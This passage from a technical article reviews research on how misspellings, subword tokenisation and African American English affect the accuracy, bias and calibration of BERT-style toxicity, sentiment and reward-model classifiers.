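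The method should be even less reliable for rare fragments, because it relies on a token having sensible neighbours before fine-tuning, and an under-trained token has none. Most of the tokens the researchers tested were whole words, many of them common. A fragment such as `##ram` also rarely stands alone, so its vector in isolation may be a poor guide to its effect inside a misspelled word.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

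The best-documented case of a spelling tied to a label involves African American English (AAE) and classifiers that detect abusive posts. AAE has its own grammar and vocabulary, and writers often spell words as they pronounce them, as in *dat* for *that*. The link between spelling and label in this case doesn't depend on small counts.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues reported that markers of African American English (AAE) correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE.

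For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained one classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then applied the classifiers to tweets whose dialect a statistical model had estimated. The classifier trained on one dataset labelled 17.3% of tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets in standard English. The classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive. The gap was narrower for a third dataset's harassment label, at 3.2% and 2.3%. Only one of eleven comparisons across the five datasets showed a significantly higher rate for standard English, and it involved a racism label that the classifier almost never used. Nobody had checked whether the tweets were abusive, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in content.

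*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports that annotators had marked 97% of the tweets identified as AAE as toxic in the test set of one of these datasets, and 71% in the test set of another. A classifier trained on the first dataset could treat every sign of AAE as a sign of abuse and still match that dataset's labels almost every time.

Xia and colleagues tried to weaken the link by training an encoder to hide a tweet's dialect from a second network. With the 71% dataset, this cut the share of non-toxic AAE tweets that the classifier labelled abusive from 20.9% to 17.7%. With the 97% dataset, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but that test set had only 49 non-toxic AAE tweets, too few for a reliable comparison. The training data probably had few such tweets too, which would make it harder for the classifier to learn that AAE can be harmless.

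#### Toxicity classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Later tests still find a gap, although some of them used old models. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a version of BERT fine-tuned on online comments, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. The median for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores must account for much of the average. Obscenity scores were also higher for AAE (0.186 versus 0.077), which suggests that swearing contributed to the gap. When calculating false alarms, Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, without having anyone read them.

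*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they relied heavily on words for social groups. The services tended to flag harmless posts in dialect, reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech, while missing hateful posts that avoided naming a group.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested reclaimed slurs more closely, using 300 posts that contained one of three slurs and that members of the affected communities had judged reclaimed or derogatory. They gave the posts to four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective, an older toxicity scorer. Agreement with the community's judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04.

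One of the moderation systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, so social media posts were an unfair test. The general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were also well behind the best models of 2026. Still, every post contained a slur, so the systems had to use the context to succeed, and they mostly failed to do so.

#### Reward models

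Developers train language models using scores from a *reward model*, which rates possible answers. Like a toxicity classifier, a reward model learns from human judgements and can absorb the same prejudices. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to convert 1,843 test items into African American English (AAE), changing both grammar and spelling. On average, 17 reward models picked the better of two answers 4 percentage points less often in the AAE version. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

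All 17 models also gave higher scores to the standard English version of an answer than to its converted version. On 2,365 pairs written by people, however, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE and two had no significant preference. Part of this difference may arise because the models penalised awkward writing in the converted text as well as dialect. In earlier work, AAE speakers rated the output of one of the two conversion methods at only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs were also an imperfect test, because they were mostly tweets with no question for the models to judge them against.

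Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found no uniform penalty for dialect in ten reward models either. On average, the models slightly favoured standard English in algorithm problems and AAE in planning problems. Yang also had the models score single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher than tokens found only in standard English, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. This could mean that the models don't penalise dialect spellings as such, but the gap could also arise because words like *Calculate* are odd answers to that question.

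### Labels, vocabulary or tokenisation

A higher error rate on AAE could come from annotators who misjudged harmless posts, from slurs and swear words that the classifier associates with abuse, or from unfamiliar spellings that the tokeniser breaks into misleading fragments. The averages above mix all three effects, so an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed to separate them.

The clearest evidence that labels depend on annotators' judgement as well as the text comes from an experiment by Sap and colleagues. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive than annotators who saw the same tweet without that information. It also describes a 2022 follow-up in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American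 English as toxic.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, found that relabelling the training data weakened the link between dialect and toxicity more effectively than techniques for correcting the model. According to *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024), Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English, and changed a toxic label if a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless. The result supports biased labels as a cause, but it doesn't fully rule out vocabulary, because GPT-3 may have toned down swear words as well as dialect. If it did, the new labels corrected for both.

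In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) found that removing profanity reduced the share of texts classified as hateful, abusive or offensive by roughly 20% to 30%. The patterns were similar whatever the grammar of the text. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the profanity test in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the effect depended on which words replaced the profanity.

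Davidson and colleagues addressed the same question by comparing only tweets that shared a keyword. Most gaps shrank, as expected if vocabulary is part of the cause, but many persisted. Among tweets containing the same sexist insult, the classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 7.4% of AAE tweets and 2.7% of standard English tweets as hate speech. Other swear words in the tweets could still explain some of that difference.

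Their classifiers used no subword tokens, only whole words reduced to their stems and sequences of up to three words. A respelled word either had its own entry or contributed nothing, and it was never split into accidental fragments. The dialect gap appeared anyway, so it doesn't require subword tokenisation. Subword tokenisation could still add to the gap in BERT-style classifiers.

Yang tested tokenisation more directly by giving nine generative models the same reasoning problems in standard English and AAE, first with their usual segmentation and then split into single characters. If subword segmentation caused the accuracy gap between the two dialects, splitting the text into characters should have narrowed it. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no significant change overall. This is good evidence that segmentation at the time of use isn't the main cause, at least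 for reasoning. It doesn't show how a model trained on characters from the start would perform, and it isn't direct evidence about toxicity.

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) scored *I can't forget you* and *Cant fuhgit you* with three systems. This pair of sentences shows why the question remains open for toxicity classifiers.

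| | Standard spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Detoxify Unbiased | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Perspective | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Neither sentence contains profanity, so ordinary vocabulary doesn't explain the difference in their scores. But the scores can't show whether the cause was a misleading fragment of *fuhgit* or a link between casual spelling and abuse in the training labels. The second sentence also lacks the word *I*, which may also have affected its score. A better test would keep the respelled sentence and change only its segmentation, then repeat the comparison in a classifier trained on corrected labels. None of these studies ran this test with a toxicity classifier.

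### When spelling is real evidence

Removing every effect of spelling would remove useful information too. Someone who writes that a film was *amazinggggg* is probably more enthusiastic than someone who writes *amazing*. A classifier with two sentiment labels can ignore the difference, but one with five grades may need it to tell a good review from an excellent one. Shortening such words before tokenisation removes the emphasis along with the stray `gg` fragments that Li and colleagues found.

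Spelling can be among the best evidence of authorship. Two people may describe the same event in the same words, except that one of them regularly writes *dont* for *don't*. Wegmann and colleagues suggest that fragments can help with such tasks by making the spelling visible. A link between *dont* and a label is therefore legitimate in an authorship classifier but spurious in a complaint detector, even if the counts are identical. A link with one author can still be an accident if it rests on only eight texts.

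Spelling can change the meaning of an abusive word. Davidson and colleagues point out that the n-word spelled with *-er* is generally a racist insult, while African Americans typically use the form with *-a* innocuously. The *-a* form occurred in about 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the standard English ones. It is evidence of harmless intent but not proof, since many white people also use it. A spelling corrector that replaced *-a* with *-er* could turn a friendly greeting into a slur before the classifier received it.

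## Why the wrong label can come with high confidence

People usually become less sure of a sentence when it contains a word they don't know. A text classifier may not, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. With two labels, the softmax simplifies to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

where the *margin* $m$ is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative". Logits of 3 and 1 give the same probability as logits of 103 and 101. Nothing in the formula measures whether the classifier saw similar text in training, so unfamiliar input lowers confidence only if it happens to shrink the margin.

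A separate confidence score doesn't necessarily help. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited decision models, a recent type of classifier that receives its question and list of labels from the user. One of them gave a medical case a probability of 0.896 for "immediate" care and a confidence of 0.632. Delaunay found that models of this size calculate confidence only from how evenly the label probabilities are spread, so the score adds no information about how familiar the input is to the model.

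### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier adds up one contribution per token, with positive numbers favouring the label "positive". Its only input is the word *superbizarre*, which BERT's tokeniser splits after `superb`. The contributions in the table are invented.

| Segmentation | First part | Rest of the word | Margin | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `superb` + fragments | +3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
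| `super` + `bizarre` | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.8 | 0.14 |

The right label is "negative", so the first segmentation produces a confident error, and in this example the confidence comes from `superb`. If `superb` had contributed nothing, the margin would have been −0.2 and the probability 0.45, so losing `bizarre` would only have left the classifier unsure.

*Temperature scaling* is the most common way to correct overconfidence. It divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax, so that with two labels

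$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}.$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the correct labels in a separate validation set the highest probability. With $T=2$, the margin falls from 2.8 to 1.4 and the probability from 0.94 to 0.80. The label is still wrong, because dividing the margin by a positive number can't change its sign.

The same $T$ also lowers the confidence of correct predictions. With the better segmentation, the probability of "negative" drops from 0.86 to 0.71. Lowering the wrong prediction's probability to 0.60 would take a $T$ of about 6.9, which would lower the correct prediction's to 0.56. The wrong prediction has the higher probability at every temperature.

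### How real encoders combine tokens

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proved that transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, can't simply add up a contribution from each token, except in trivial cases. Attention takes a weighted average, with weights that sum to one, so *perfect* repeated five times gives the same average as *perfect* once, whereas a sum would be five times as large. The proof ignores position vectors, but ordinary transformers that use them behaved similarly. Even after training on artificial texts whose labels followed a sum, they gave almost the same output however often *perfect* occurred.

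Leemann and colleagues propose a different approximation, which gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$m = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose a text contains a misleading fragment with a value of 3.0 and nine neutral tokens with values of zero. If all ten tokens are equally important, the fragment gets a weight of 0.1, the margin is 0.3 and the probability of "positive" is 0.57. If the fragment's $e^s$ is nine times that of each neutral token, its weight is 0.5 and the probability is 0.82. Adding the values without weights would give 0.95 in both cases. A misleading fragment therefore does the most damage when its value is large and the other tokens are much less important.

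In tests on classifiers of film and restaurant reviews, this approximation predicted the effect of removing up to ten random tokens with as much as 70% less error than the next best method. In one film review, the word *the* had a positive value but so little importance that other words easily outweighed it.

Addition is still a useful first approximation. BERT's token values had a rank correlation of 0.62 with scores from simple word counts, like the one calculated for `##ram` in the previous section. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) also found that shuffling the words around a word hardly changed its contribution to a BERT classifier's decision. However, a fragment's contribution probably depends more on its neighbours than a whole word's does, as with `mob` in the familiar word *mobilize*.

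### Lost information and wrong information

If a misspelling only removes information, the prediction should move towards the *base rate*, the share of each label in the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that predictions generally moved closer to the base rate as inputs became less like the training data. In their image classifiers, the vectors of unfamiliar inputs shrank in the later layers. The output then depended mostly on the network's fixed bias terms, which on their own produced roughly the base rate.

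Only one of the datasets contained text. A small version of BERT classified Amazon reviews by customers who were absent from the training data. Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the model got wrong, to increase the difference from the training data. Wrong predictions tend to be less confident even on familiar text, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar text.

The base rate can be far from 0.5. If 90% of a spam filter's training messages were legitimate, the filter should give an unreadable message a probability of about 0.9 of being legitimate. High confidence in a wrong label therefore doesn't alone show that a fragment misled the classifier.

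Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the average, as expected, but adding random specks raised them and moved them further from the average. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the specks acted as false evidence of age, much as `superb` acts as false evidence of praise.

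#### Telling them apart

Researchers could separate the two effects in a text classifier by comparing the margins for three versions of each text: with the word spelled correctly, with the word misspelled, and without the word. Suppose a negative word gives a margin of −1.8 and removing it gives 0. If the misspelling gives −0.7, the classifier has lost some of the word's meaning. If it gives +1.0, the fragments have pushed the classifier towards the wrong label. Removing a word can make a sentence odd, so the comparison would also need neutral replacement words.

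Another test is to train the same classifier on data with different label frequencies. Errors caused by lost information should shift toward whichever label is more common in the training data, while a misleading fragment should keep producing the same wrong label. Splitting the same spelling into different tokens would then show whether the segmentation caused the error. The calibration studies described below mostly report averages over whole test sets, which mix the two effects.

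#### Extreme scores for invented words

Invented words provide some evidence that BERT doesn't always give unfamiliar words neutral vectors. *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) trained a small network to predict how strongly people associate a word with each of 11 senses and parts of the body, using human ratings of real words rescaled to run from 0 to 1. BERT read each word on its own, and the network's input was the vector from the special marker that classifiers also use.

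When given pronounceable invented words, the network scored *crilollering* 1.00 for hearing, *ancechuttos* 0.98 for taste and *rehotes* 0.90 for sight. It therefore did not move towards the average for these unfamiliar words.

These examples are far from typical. The researchers generated ten candidates from each of 63,975 real words, removed those too close to existing words, and selected the 12 highest-scoring words for each sense or body part. Some extreme scores are to be expected among hundreds of thousands of candidates. The average score of all the invented words would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give it.

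The scores partly matched people's judgments. Gupta and colleagues asked 281 students to choose the three words out of seven that best fitted a given sense or body part. The students' choices correlated significantly with the scores for 6 of the 11 senses and body parts, including hearing (0.69) and internal bodily sensations (0.73). People may therefore share some of the associations that BERT found in the letters. But the students had to choose three words even if none suggested anything to them, so their choices don't show that *crilollering* deserves a score of 1.00. The scores are also predicted ratings, not probabilities of a label, so they don't directly measure a classifier's confidence.

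### Overconfidence after fine-tuning

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the predictions with a probability of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

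where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ the total. If a classifier gives 100 texts a probability of 0.9 and gets 70 of them right, the error is 0.2. The result depends on the choice of bins, and with few predictions per bin it tends to be too high.

Fine-tuning encourages large margins. The usual training loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, so raising $p$ lowers the loss even after the classifier has learned to choose that label. Training can therefore make a classifier more confident in its errors without changing any of the labels it predicts. In the *superbizarre* example, doubling every contribution would raise the probability of the wrong label from 0.94 to 0.996.

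In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) found that the confidence of RoBERTa and T5, another pre-trained model, kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, including in wrong predictions. The table shows their results for T5 after training on MNLI. HANS contains sentence pairs whose shared words often suggest the wrong answer, and ANLI is designed to be difficult.

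| Test set | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when wrong, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5% | 96.5% | 84.1% | 74.2% |
| HANS | 55.1% | 94.0% | 90.3% | 82.0% |
| ANLI | 31.3% | 83.8% | 86.4% | 76.6% |

On ANLI, T5 was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Temperature scaling lowered its confidence by about ten points, but that confidence remained far above its accuracy. The ANLI texts had ordinary spelling, so a classifier can be overconfident even without the added difficulty of misspellings.

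Earlier results were more favourable. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found BERT and RoBERTa well calibrated on test data similar to their training data. Differences in training length and test difficulty can explain some of the disagreement. Gasparin and Detommaso (2024), in *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT on SNLI and measured a calibration error of 0.05 on SNLI and 0.136 on MNLI.

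A classifier's confidence can also stay high when a sentence no longer makes sense. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) reports an experiment that put the words of the second sentence in each MNLI pair in alphabetical order. RoBERTa kept its original prediction in 79% of cases, with an average confidence of about 95%. The familiar words were apparently enough to produce these predictions, even out of order.

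#### Errors hidden by high accuracy

A classifier that makes few errors can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be seriously overconfident when it is wrong. Suppose it is right on 97 of 100 texts and gives every prediction a probability of 0.99. Its ECE is only 0.02, although it is 99% confident in each of its three wrong predictions.

*When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* (Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned transformers were more accurate than logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, but markedly overconfident. Standard measures sometimes made the transformers look better calibrated than logistic regression because their many correct predictions outweighed the errors. The paper proposes a score that balances correct and incorrect predictions within each confidence bin, and by this score the transformers were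 much worse calibrated.

Logistic regression is an imperfect reference point. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that logistic regression is overconfident too, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of training examples. This overconfidence is small when examples far outnumber features, but a text classifier can easily have tens of thousands of features, one for each word.

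### Calibration under typing errors

In *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured how spelling errors affect BERT's calibration. They fine-tuned it to assign one of six emotions to English tweets, then altered characters in a growing share of the test text. For example, *confident* became *confdient* and *take* became *tkae*. The last column of the table is an estimate, the sum of the accuracy and the ECE, and assumes that BERT was overconfident at every confidence level.

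| Noise | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 0.020 | 0.019 | 95% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 0.099 | 0.096 | 93% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 0.220 | 0.215 | 90% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 0.291 | 0.284 | 81% |
| 40% | 37.3% | 0.321 | 0.313 | 69% |
| 50% | 31.2% | 0.301 | 0.292 | 61% |

By this estimate, confidence fell as noise increased, but at first much more slowly than accuracy. Between clean text and 20% noise, accuracy dropped by 25 points and confidence by only about 5. Even if every correct label at 20% noise had a probability of 1, the wrong labels must have had an average probability of at least 0.68. Between 30% and 50% noise, confidence fell about as fast as accuracy. Confidence was therefore the least reliable warning of falling accuracy at moderate noise, which is closer to ordinary careless typing.

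Temperature scaling barely helped because Zhang and colleagues had chosen $T$ on clean text, where BERT was already well calibrated. $T$ averaged 1.03, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. On two other tasks, BERT was more overconfident on clean text, so $T$ was higher, averaging 1.52 and 1.71. These temperatures reduced the calibration error on noisy text by about 40%. The calibration results average over typos and noise that replaced whole words, so they don't show how much temperature scaling helps with typos alone.

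Zhang and colleagues then adjusted $T$ to the amount of noise. They measured how much the average entropy of BERT's predictions rose from clean to noisy text, and increased $T$ by the same proportion. A 50% rise in entropy would turn a $T$ of 1.2 into 1.8. On the emotion task, this raised the average $T$ to 2.69 and cut the average ECE from 0.217 to 0.076. Ordinary temperature scaling cut it to 0.212. The method adjusts confidence for whole batches of text and doesn't correct any labels.

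#### Adjusting confidence text by text

Gasparin and Detommaso use a measure of familiarity instead. They calculate the distance $d$ between a text's vector and its nearest neighbours in the training data, then mix the classifier's prediction with equal probabilities for all $K$ labels:

$$p'_k = e^{-\phi d}\,p_k + \big(1-e^{-\phi d}\big)\frac{1}{K}.$$

The constant $\phi$ controls how quickly confidence falls with distance. In one example, a classifier gave the film review phrase *simple in form but rich with human events* a probability of 1.0 for the correct label. When four of the eight words contained errors, it gave the opposite label a probability of 1.0. The adjustment lowered this to 0.58, which means the original prediction had a weight of only 0.16. The clean phrase still had a probability of 0.99 for the correct label after the adjustment.

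The errors in this example, such as *r8ch* for *rich*, are harsher than most typos. But the method also reduced RoBERTa's calibration error at every noise level tested on two datasets. Like temperature scaling, it never changes the predicted label. It could also fail on a word like *superbizarre*, because if `superb` moves the text's vector close to the vectors of genuine positive reviews, the distance will be small and the confidence will stay high.

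#### Very high probabilities

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested Laya, a decision model built on the encoders mmBERT and ModernBERT. Software often acts on such a model's answer only if its probability exceeds a threshold, chosen so that, say, 95% of the accepted answers are correct. Brom found that with thresholds chosen on clean text, the accuracy of accepted answers fell below the target when the text contained ordinary typing errors.

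In Brom's tests, a single typo changed even an answer with a probability of 0.9999. For the top label to have that probability, its logit must exceed every other by at least $\ln(0.9999/0.0001) \approx 9.2$, more than three times the margin in the *superbizarre* example. One typo can therefore change the logits greatly. However, the tests included typos chosen to cause errors, so this result doesn't show how often an accidental typo would do the same.

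### Good calibration with a misleading cue

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still depend on a spurious signal. Suppose 90% of the texts with *dont* are complaints, in both the training and the test data, and the classifier gives each one a 0.9 probability of being a complaint. Its calibration error on these texts is zero. If it then receives texts from a different source, where only half of those with *dont* are complaints, the error rises to 0.4. The original test data would not have revealed this problem, because the signal was equally reliable there and in the training data.

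Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for low expected calibration error (ECE) alongside reliance on shortcuts in five models, including BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on eight datasets. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if the three tokens that contributed most to it were among the 5% of tokens most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On a set of news articles, 92% to 97% of predictions met this definition, yet every model had an ECE of only 0.01. For BERT on the sentiment of tweets, 80% of predictions met it and the ECE was 0.02.

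Bihani and Rayz's results support the claim that a well-calibrated model can still rely on shortcuts. They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results don't establish this. On a hate speech dataset, more than 90% of predictions were based on shortcuts, yet calibration was poor, with errors between 0.36 and 0.48.

The calibration errors on the datasets with two labels are also suspiciously high. BERT had an ECE of 0.44 on film reviews, although its F1 score was about 0.92. With only two labels, the predicted one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so an error this large would require BERT to assign a probability barely above 0.5 to its prediction on most of the reviews it got right. More likely, the calculation used the probability of one fixed label instead of the predicted one.

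Bihani and Rayz also define shortcuts broadly. Like Ravuru and Srivastava's formula for spurious correlations, their definition covers useful words such as *awesome*. They do separate such words from punctuation, function words and fragments, which were more common as shortcuts in the hate speech and irony datasets than in news or film reviews. But they don't report fragments separately, so we can't tell from their figures how often a well-calibrated classifier relies on a misleading piece of a word.

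## Error rates on misspelled and dialect English

BERT often mislabels a misspelled adjective when it appears alone, but a sentence usually contains other words that indicate the right label. A classifier's error rate on sentences depends heavily on which words are misspelled.

### BERT in 2020

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *User Generated Data*, wanted to know whether BERT could handle text that job applicants type on their phones. They misspelled 5% to 20% of the words in two sets of film reviews and in STS-B, which contains sentence pairs that people have scored for similarity of meaning. BERT did worse on all three datasets. The paper only plots the sentiment results for the reviews, but it gives figures for STS-B with three tokenisers. The table shows the correlation between the model's scores and the human ones.

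| Words misspelled | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| One token per word | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Pieces of up to six letters | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

BERT's correlation fell by a third when one word in ten was misspelled. Kumar and colleagues blame fragments with unrelated meanings, such as the `rat` in *rathee*, a misspelling of *rather*. The second row casts doubt on that explanation. It is for a tokeniser with one token per word, which produces no fragments and presumably turns a misspelled word into an unknown token. With 20% of words misspelled, the correlation fell by 68% with this tokeniser, compared with 61% for WordPiece. Losing the words seems to have been at least as harmful as splitting them. The comparison is rough, because BERT was trained on WordPiece tokens and did worse with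 the other tokenisers even on clean text.

*Adv-BERT* reports how much a typo's effect on accuracy depends on which word is misspelled. The researchers ranked the words in film-review sentences by their *gradients*, which estimate how much a small change to a word's vector would affect the classifier's loss. They then put typos in the most influential words, the least influential words or random ones. The table shows BERT's accuracy on 872 sentences.

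| Typos allowed | Most influential words | Random words | Least influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

One typo in the most influential word made about a quarter of the correct predictions wrong, while one in the least influential word did so for little more than 1%. All three columns overstate the harm from accidental typos, because the researchers tried many typos and stopped when one caused an error. In the middle column, the word was chosen at random, but the typo was still found this way. Such a search can push accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing even if each typo's effect is random, so the 39.3% doesn't show that fragments pushed BERT towards the wrong label.

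The same misspelled sentences lowered accuracy less for a classifier that used GloVe, an older method with one vector per whole word. One typo in the most influential word reduced its accuracy from 85.4% to 79.0%. The typos weren't chosen to fool this classifier, so this drop may be closer to the effect of an accidental typo in an important word. But GloVe also doesn't split words into fragments as BERT does, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

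The effect of misspellings also depends on the task. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes a 2007 experiment in which two simple classifiers sorted news articles and forum posts by topic. Misspelling up to 40% of the words did less harm than expected, probably because many of those words said little about the topic and plenty of informative ones remained. A short film review may have only one word that reveals the writer's opinion, so misspelling that word could do more harm.

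### Vocabulary size and typos

The 2020 experiments used a BERT model that was already pre-trained, so they couldn't show how its tokeniser affected the results. Wegmann and colleagues pre-trained a new model of the same size for each of 12 byte-pair tokenisers, using 750 million tokens of mixed text. They fine-tuned the models on four GLUE tasks in which spelling shouldn't affect the answer: sentiment, duplicate questions and two kinds of inference. They also used five tasks that depend on how a text is written, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author.

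The table shows average scores for five vocabulary sizes. A published program added the typos by changing random characters and using a list of common misspellings. Another program simulated the dialects.

| Vocabulary entries | Original text | With typos | With simulated dialect | Tasks that depend on form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 61.9 |
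| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 | 63.2 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 63.6 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 | 63.1 |

Typos lowered scores by 13.3 points when the tokeniser had 32,000 entries, but by only 6.9 when it had 500. A tokeniser with 500 entries splits nearly every word into very short pieces, so the model has to learn to combine them, and a wrong letter changes only a few. When Wegmann and colleagues pre-trained the models on books and web pages instead, the losses were similar, at 12.4 and 6.8 points.

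The small vocabulary is still a poor choice for mostly clean text. If a share $q$ of the texts has typos like these, the average scores are

$$81.7 - 13.3q \quad\text{and}\quad 78.5 - 6.9q$$

for 32,000 and 500 entries. The smaller vocabulary is better only if $q$ exceeds 0.5, so more than half of the texts would have to be this badly misspelled. In the paper's example, *Where can I find ethical hackers?* becomes *Wher're cacn I fien ethical hackprs?*, with errors in four of six words. Few real texts are that bad.

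A very large vocabulary didn't help with typos either. A vocabulary of 64,000 entries gives `teh` its own token, but most typos are too rare to get one. The text used to fit the tokeniser made little difference. Tokenisers fitted to Twitter, Wikipedia and biomedical abstracts scored 68.7, 68.3 and 68.9 on the texts with typos, so Twitter's informal spelling gave no clear advantage.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the fine-tuning data also contained typos. If so, the losses would probably be larger for a classifier fine-tuned only on clean text.

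### Why simulated dialect cost so little

Simulated dialect lowered scores by 1.8 to 2.0 points at every vocabulary size. A loss caused by broken words should have varied with the vocabulary, as the loss from typos did. But the dialect program, Multi-VALUE, mainly changes grammar. In an example from Wegmann and colleagues, *How do I hire an ethical hacker?* becomes *How do I hire me an ethical hacker?*, which adds one common word and leaves the others whole. This is also a much smaller change than misspelling more than half of the words, so the two columns don't represent equal amounts of variation.

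The researchers tried to convert each text into one of five dialects, chosen at random: Appalachian, Chicano, Colloquial Singapore, Indian or Urban African American English. Depending on the task, 3% to 18% of the texts failed to convert and stayed in standard English. If 18% were unchanged, an average loss of 2.0 points across all texts would mean a loss of about 2.4 points on the converted texts.

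The examples contain no respellings such as *dat* for *that*, the feature of written dialect most likely to produce unfamiliar fragments. Rules that alter standard sentences also miss much of speakers' vocabulary and the situations in which they use it. The small loss is therefore evidence that BERT can handle some unfamiliar grammar, but not that it can handle dialect as people write it. It is consistent with the higher error rates of toxicity classifiers on real tweets in African American English.

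### Predicting the scores from tokens

The smallest vocabulary did worst on the tasks that depend on form, even though small fragments expose details of spelling. A larger vocabulary may help more because it can store whole variants as single tokens. For example, *jumper*, the British word for a sweater, becomes a single token only at 64,000 entries. But the three largest vocabularies differ by less than a point, and each score comes from one training run.

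Pre-training a BERT for every candidate tokeniser takes a lot of compute, so Wegmann and colleagues looked for a way to predict the results with less. They trained a logistic regression for each task, using only the presence or absence of each token. For most tasks with two texts, the features were pairs of tokens, one from each text. The scores of these classifiers correlated with BERT's at 0.86, both on the tasks that should ignore spelling and on those that depend on it.

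The total token count was a much worse predictor. More tokens went with lower scores on the first group of tasks (a correlation of −0.45) and higher scores on the second (0.37). A count that ignores the labels can't predict both. Logistic regression is trained on the labels, so it can capture whether a particular token is useful for the task.

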